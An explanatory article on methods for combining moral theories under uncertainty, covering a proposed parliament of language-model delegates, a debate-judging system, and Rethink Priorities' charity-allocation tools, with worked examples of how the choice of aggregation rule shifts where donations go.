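Around 2023, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed an Automated Parliament in which each delegate represents a moral theory and consists of three language models. A generator writes an answer to a question, a modifier revises the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1. The answers pass from delegate to delegate until every delegate has revised them. The parliament then adds up the evaluators' scores, weighted by credence, and picks the answer with the highest total.

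A weighted sum determines the final choice, and any negotiation happens during the revisions. Training would reward a modifier when its revision suits its own theory and when it suits all the theories together. The modifier would also get a bonus for producing the highest-scoring answer, but only if its own theory rated that answer well enough. This condition is meant to stop delegates from simply pleasing the others.

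Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples of answers that people had scored on three theories, then asked for scores on 20 new ones. For comparison, they asked the chatbots for a single score per answer, without examples. The first method reduced the total squared error from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT.

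This is weak evidence even for the evaluators. The two conditions differed in both the examples and the number of scores, so we can't tell which caused the improvement. The published scores also show that giving 0.8 to every answer on every theory would have produced an error of 3.66, which is lower than ChatGPT's error with examples. The test didn't include revising, bargaining or choosing between answers.

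*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes CHAL, a more recent system in which language models debate and the user sets the ethical framework of the model that judges the debate. Researchers can use CHAL to study how a framework affects the conclusions, but choosing a judge's framework is a different task from combining several frameworks by weight.

### Dividing money between charities

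Rethink Priorities released its Moral Parliament Tool in 2024. The user assigns delegates to worldviews, which differ on who matters, what is valuable and how much risk is acceptable. The tool calculates the value of 19 hypothetical charity projects under each worldview, then divides a budget among the projects using whichever rule the user selects.

In one demonstration, the researchers based the delegates on a 2019 survey of people in the effective altruism movement, about two-thirds of whom were utilitarians. The parliament chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Changing only the rule changed the result:

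| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing catastrophes |
| Weighted sum | AI risk and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Several projects in different areas |
| Nash bargaining, or a market without bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

The same general pattern held with or without diminishing returns to extra money. Part of the contrast arises because the tool is designed so that ranked-choice voting always gives all the money to a single project.

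A 2026 successor, the Donor Compass, gives exact figures. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a donor has $10 million and two worldviews with the same moral weights. One, with 20% credence, is neutral about risk. The other, with 80%, gives little weight to the most optimistic estimates of what a fund might achieve. Their scores are:

| Fund | Risk-neutral (20%) | Sceptical (80%) |
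|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

If the $10 million is divided among the worldviews by credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. The weighted sum gives it all to Sentinel Bio, even though that fund scores as enormously harmful under the worldview with 80% of the credence. With these scores, GiveWell would get the money only if credence in the risk-neutral worldview fell below about 4.4%.

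With narrow range normalisation, the weighted sum would still choose Sentinel Bio. The AI fund's score stretches the sceptical scale so far that Sentinel Bio scores 98% as high as GiveWell on it and wins overall by 0.98 to 0.80. Without the AI fund, GiveWell wins by 0.80 to 0.20. The AI fund is a dominated option, scoring lower than Sentinel Bio on both worldviews, but including it changes where $10 million goes. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* likewise warns that small changes to the list of projects can radically change the results.

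Rethink Priorities now uses these rules to allocate real donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, pools donations and divides them among charitable funds. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model behind the fund runs six aggregation rules, assigns each a credence, and averages the resulting allocations.

Averaging keeps any one rule from deciding everything, but how much credence to give each rule is still a matter of judgement. An average can also be Pareto-dominated even when none of the allocations it combines is. For example, if one rule gave Jane's whole donation to fertility treatment and another gave it all to contraception, an equally weighted average would split the money between two causes whose effects cancel out.
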